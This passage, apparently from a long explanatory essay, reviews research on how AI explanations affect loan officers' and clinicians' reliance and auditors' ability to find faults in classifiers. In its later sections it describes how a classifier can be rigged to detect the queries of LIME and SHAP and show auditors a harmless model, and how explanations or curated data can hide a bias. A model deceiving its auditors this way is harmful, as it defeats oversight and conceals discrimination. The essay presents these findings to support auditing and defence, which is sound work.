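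A simpler change is to replace the prose explanation with the model's probabilities. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen and colleagues gave people visual puzzles along with predictions from a model that was wrong 40% of the time. When the model was wrong, people who saw probabilities for each possible answer answered correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation. Each group had only 20 people, and the overall difference among the types of help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw predictions from different models, so the mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

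The pattern reversed on logic questions from the US law school admission test, where people shown written explanations corrected 47.5% of the model's mistakes, compared with 35.0% for people shown probabilities. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people shown only the prediction. A reader can follow a written argument step by step and find the gap in it, which is much harder with a description of a visual pattern. Showing probabilities therefore can't replace explanations in general, and a probability helps only if it is lower when the model is likely to be wrong.

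Another idea is to show what the model concluded from each source of data. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time, and half also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The separate verdicts made people follow correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but override wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%).

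Showing people the two verdicts did harm when the verdicts matched, reducing overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but people took it as confirmation. All the verdicts also came from the same language model, so they were not independent opinions. The researchers suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means. This would help only in a system where conflicts predict mistakes.

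Dreyfuss and Hoong instead showed reviewers less information. In their study, loan specialists judged real applications with no AI, with the model's estimated chance of repayment, or with only an indication of whether that chance was above or below a threshold.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Full estimate | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
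| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

A cautious specialist who sees an estimate of 55% might refuse the applicant. The same specialist approves when shown only "above 50%", because that group includes everyone from 50% to 100%, and most of them will repay. The threshold has to be the estimate at which the model alone would switch from refusing to approving. That was 50% here because both kinds of mistake cost the same, but it would be 90% for the lender that loses nine times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Specialists also decided about 7% faster when shown only the side of the threshold than when shown the full estimate.

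This design improves decisions by getting people to follow the model, so it won't help them catch its mistakes. The specialists had no relevant information that the model lacked, and following it every time would have been right in 82% of cases. Where officers do have extra information, a bare "above 50%" doesn't show them whether the model's estimate was close to 50% or close to 100%. The researchers also knew the outcome only for applicants the original lender had approved.

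### A review procedure for the loan applications

A lender could combine these findings as follows.

1. Choose which applications officers review. Good candidates are those with scores near the threshold and those where the applicant has supplied new information. This is mostly inference. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accepting the model's answer when it was clearly more confident in one option, and keeping the person's answer otherwise, would have raised accuracy on the visual puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%, but they worked this out afterwards and didn't test it on new people.

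2. Have the officer record a decision before seeing the prediction. The meal experiment supports this as a way to reduce over-reliance, though not as a way to raise overall accuracy.

3. Show the prediction with the repayment rate of past borrowers who had similar scores. The evidence on confidence displays is mixed, so this is a judgement. If the lender finds that its officers add nothing to the model, the experiment with loan specialists favours a plain "above" or "below" the threshold.

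4. Put the source document beside each reason. Suppose an applicant has an income of 50,000, card use of 60% and one missed payment, which gives a score of −0.3 and a refusal. The officer opens the bank's record, sees that the payment arrived on time and corrects the entry. The score rises to +0.2 and the lender approves the loan. The maze experiments and Sun's study support making checks this easy, but neither involved loans.

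5. If the officer and the model still disagree, ask a senior officer to decide from the corrected application alone, without seeing either answer. The support comes from recombining answers that people had already given, not from a working review. If the officers are right 70% of the time and the model 80%, a hundred applications would need about 138 human decisions. Because this step lets more wrong predictions through, a lender that cares mainly about catching them should give the senior officer the first officer's written reasons, which is an untested compromise.

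6. Train officers on finished loans, with the outcome after each one, and later send them the results of their own approvals. The only support for pairing this with explanations is the comparison between studies.

7. Try the whole procedure on some officers, chosen at random, while the others review as before. Count the wrong predictions that each group follows, the right ones it overrides and the minutes it spends. No experiment has tested these steps in combination, and officers who must record a decision, open documents and await a colleague's verdict may start to skip some of them when applications pile up.

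## Using explanations to find faults in the classifier

A lender that reviews applications one at a time can correct individual mistakes, but mistakes caused by a fault in the classifier will recur. Someone then has to decide whether to deploy, correct or withdraw the whole system. Explanations might help by showing what the classifier relies on. For example, a high rank for the field "case state" shows that a police model uses information it won't have in practice.

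### Faults that explanations have revealed

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar discovery in intensive care. Deasy and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in hospital from a large set of records, without first selecting the variables. A closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. If priests changed their visiting habits, the model could misjudge patients' chances, and staff might act too late or treat patients unnecessarily. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and other methods to show that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts.

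Any doctor would find a priest's visit out of place in a list of medical predictors, but a loan officer may see nothing wrong with "postcode" in a list of reasons unless they know who lives in each area.

### Comparing recourse between groups

Some faults don't show in any single explanation. Suppose the lender's formula also subtracted 0.6 from applicants in the east of the city. Two applicants each have an income of 40,000, card use of 50% and one missed payment. The one in the west scores −0.4 and would get the loan by reducing card use to 36%, while the one in the east scores −1.0 and would have to reduce it to 16%. Both could receive accurate letters, and neither would learn that the applicant in the east had a harder target.

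Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, propose a program called AReS that shows such targets side by side in a short list of two-part rules. The outer part names a group, such as applicants in the east, and the inner part gives a change that would reverse refusals in that group, such as "card use from 50% to 16%". The program chooses rules that best balance making the changes effective, covering as many refused people as possible, using features that are easy to change, and keeping the changes small. In the experiments, each list could have at most 20 rules and ten groups. A loan manager can choose which features define the groups, such as race or gender.

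To estimate how hard each feature is to change, AReS uses people's comparisons of pairs of features:

P(feature i is harder to change than j) = e^β(i) / (e^β(i) + e^β(j))

Here β measures how hard a feature is to change. If 80% of people say that raising income is harder than reducing card use, their β values differ by log 4, or about 1.4. Rawal and Lakkaraju only simulated these comparisons.

A user study of AReS tested whether people could use its summaries to detect discrimination. The study used a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others. Twenty-one participants saw either an AReS summary or averages of the changes computed for individuals. Another 36 people saw one or the other for a neural network and a logistic regression with racial biases. In each pair of figures, the first is for AReS and the second is for the averages.

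| Biased model | Noticed a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Set of rules | 90% against 20% | 70% against 0% |
| Neural network | 88.9% against 44.4% | 55.6% against 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% against 88.9% | 66.7% against 44.4% |

The largest difference came from a model that was itself a set of two-part rules. An AReS summary has the same form, which probably made the bias easier to display. With logistic regression, AReS had no advantage in helping people notice the bias. The groups were also very small. Every model was biased, so the study doesn't show how often people would see discrimination in a fair model.

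A summary can also be wrong about the model. For a random forest trained on the German credit data, the recommended changes would have reversed only 39.9% of refusals, compared with 99.6% for logistic regression. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can hide real biases, especially against groups with few members in the data, or report biases that don't exist. They recommend showing each rule's accuracy alongside the rule and treating the results as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

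### Loan officers who avoided the explanation

A tool that reveals discrimination is useful only if people look at it and act on what they see. Chan (2026) tested this in *Preference for Explainable AI*, using real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers for pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI system rated one borrower's chance of default at under 10% and the other's at over 90%. Participants could follow the system and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

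In Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), one explanation vaguely described how the system worked, a second added SHAP values for financial features, and a third also added them for race and gender. Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that participants were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to treat the borrowers equally when the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk. These figures imply an increase from about 18% to about 26%, so most participants still followed the system. Their beliefs about its accuracy didn't account for the change, which suggests that those who overrode it objected to the discrimination itself.

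In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants could choose whether to see a risk prediction and its explanation. About 80% chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants who received a $1.00 bonus if the loan was repaid were more likely to look at the prediction than those who received a fixed $0.50 bonus, but they were also 8.8 points more likely to avoid the explanation.

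The difference in avoidance almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, which the registered plan specified as whether a phone number was odd or even. People paid for repayment therefore seem to have been avoiding information that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable, not simply trying to save time.

Other participants disapproved of this. When they could pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus, they took 13.3% of the earnings of people who were paid for repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. Their penalties were 51.0% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

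An organisation shouldn't leave the search for discrimination to staff whose bonuses depend on repayment, or hide the explanation unless staff click to see it. It also can't rely on overrides to correct the fault. An officer who approves an applicant the system wrongly penalised has helped that applicant, but the system will penalise the next one in the same way unless somebody reports the problem.

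Chan's second experiment tested whether people recognise when an explanation would be useful, in a setting where fairness and profit did not conflict. Participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan that the AI system had labelled high-risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

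This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap caused the label, a participant who knows about the certificate has good reason to doubt the label, but the certificate matters much less if something else caused it. Yet the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when a short tutorial explained the reasoning. Low demand for explanations is therefore weak evidence that staff don't need them, and a lender might benefit more from them by teaching officers to combine them with what they already know.

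### Readable models and unusual apartments

People who do look at an explanation may still miss the fault. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its full formula or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

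The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the researchers had invented as a test. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula stayed closer to this price than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, had the same result. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so they understood the model but didn't use that understanding to correct it.

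The other two experiments suggest that people overlooked the odd apartment because they had too much to read. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A developer could find this fault without reviewers by entering one-bedroom apartments with more and more bathrooms and watching the predicted price climb.

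### Cues nobody suspected

Finding an accidental cue in an image is harder, because the explanation contains no word for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on such cues. In a dataset of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to the image of every child who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to recognise the tag instead of the bones. Other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

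To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added it to images that lacked it:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added / all images tested

The test used images that the model had placed in another class. A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue.

Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but none of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that ignored it, so a developer could try to repair a sound model.

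Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible accidental cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
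|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, but people still did not reject it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen to test. Somebody therefore has to suspect the tag first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may work even for unknown cues.

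### Clinicians and biased X-ray models

In the respiratory failure experiment mentioned earlier, Jabbour and colleagues made the fault as visible as they could. The University of Michigan gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had a baseline accuracy of 73%. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not significant.

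Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice the obviously irrelevant regions and stop relying on the predictions. She recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before deployment. The result is strong evidence against counting on clinicians to catch such faults during ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about auditors, because each clinician saw only a handful of cases and had to diagnose the patients rather than judge the model. An auditor who compared heat maps from a hundred elderly patients might well notice that they all highlighted bones. But comparing the model's error rates for patients over and under 80 would reveal the fault without heat maps.

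### Explanations that hide a bias

Explanations can also be designed to mislead people. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed this with a bail classifier that used race and gender. Their program approximates a classifier with simple rules that leave out features users would object to and include ones they would expect, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules as when they saw its real ones. If other features together reveal a person's race, such rules can match all of the classifier's decisions without mentioning race, so even a perfect faithfulness score wouldn't expose the omission.

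Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, left the explanation methods alone and rigged the classifier. Many of the made-up records that LIME and SHAP submit don't look like real people. A dishonest lender can train a detector to recognise such records and build a system that works as follows:

output for record x = biased model's output, if x looks real

output for record x = harmless model's output, if x looks made up

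Real applicants get the biased decisions, while the explanation methods mostly query the harmless model and report its reasons.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack on the COMPAS re-arrest data with nearly identical results. The attack's success depended on the detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of made-up records the detector catches with the share of flagged records that are made up. The attack on LIME became much more effective once the score passed 0.75, while the attack on SHAP improved gradually from about 0.5. Multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value resisted the attack better than either method alone, but nobody had yet built a detector specifically to defeat the combination.

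*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) also repeated the attack and reports that a quality score called AXE always rated the correct explanation above the false ones. This would help an auditor whose candidate explanations already include the correct one. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a company can hide unfairness even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

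A company can mislead people without rigging anything, as Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) show in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw these plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and profiles of similar candidates.

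Everything on the screen was true, but people who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule. Counting predicted passes by race and gender would have revealed it, because the model predicted a pass for 0% of Black men and 100% of everyone else.

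*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP, on people without expertise in machine learning. Participants who better understood a biased model perceived more bias in it and trusted it less. An explanation helps people notice bias when it makes the objectionable feature easy to see, and adding detail can hide that feature.

### Testing the classifier directly

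If the suspected trait is one of the classifier's inputs, the simplest test is to change only that trait. For the applicant in the east of the city, changing her district would raise her score from −1.0 to −0.4. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes a test of this kind that researchers at Lehigh University ran on commercial language models. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. The test should also be harder to evade than LIME or SHAP, because a detector is unlikely to flag a real application with one plausible change.

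Changing a trait to see whether the prediction changes reveals nothing if the classifier doesn't use that trait directly. A lender could remove the district from its formula and use the branch where people applied, which would have much the same effect. An explanation would list "branch", and a reader who knew the city might recognise the problem. Even if no reader noticed, comparing approval rates in the east and the west would show a gap. The gap alone doesn't prove unfair treatment, because repayment rates may also differ. The lender should check whether people with the same score repay equally often in both districts.

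Some faults lie in what the model is built to predict. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* describes how Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care. Patients who get less care than they need cost less, however ill they are. Predicting need instead would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A faithful explanation of the original model could have listed sensible medical reasons, because the model predicted cost well and the fault was in using cost in place of need.

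The best direct test for a cue that nobody suspects is to try the model somewhere else. The same article reports that the Epic sepsis model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time in an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, while the vendor reported 76% to 83%. Such a drop shows that something is wrong, and explanations can then help developers look for the cause.

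| Fault | What an explanation contributes | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| An input that makes no sense, such as a priest's visit | Names it, which may be enough | Retrain without it and compare |
| A protected trait among the inputs | Names it, unless someone has rigged the model or left it out | Change only that trait |
| A stand-in for the trait, such as the branch | Names the stand-in, which the reader must recognise | Compare decisions and outcomes between groups |
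| Harder recourse for one group | A group summary shows the difference | Calculate the required changes for everyone refused |
| A suspected cue in an image | A heat map may show it, with false alarms | Add the cue and count the changed predictions |
| An unsuspected cue | Little reliable help | Test on data from elsewhere |
| The wrong target | Almost nothing | Compare groups on the outcome that matters |

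Explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test, especially when the features have names and the reader knows the field. The medical checklist *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends combining explanations of the whole model with measures of how it treats different groups.

A company can also cheat on group comparisons. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows how a company could alter the data it gives an auditor so that its decisions appear to meet a fairness standard, and tests statistical methods for detecting this. An auditor should therefore select the applications from the lender's complete records instead of accepting a sample the lender has prepared.
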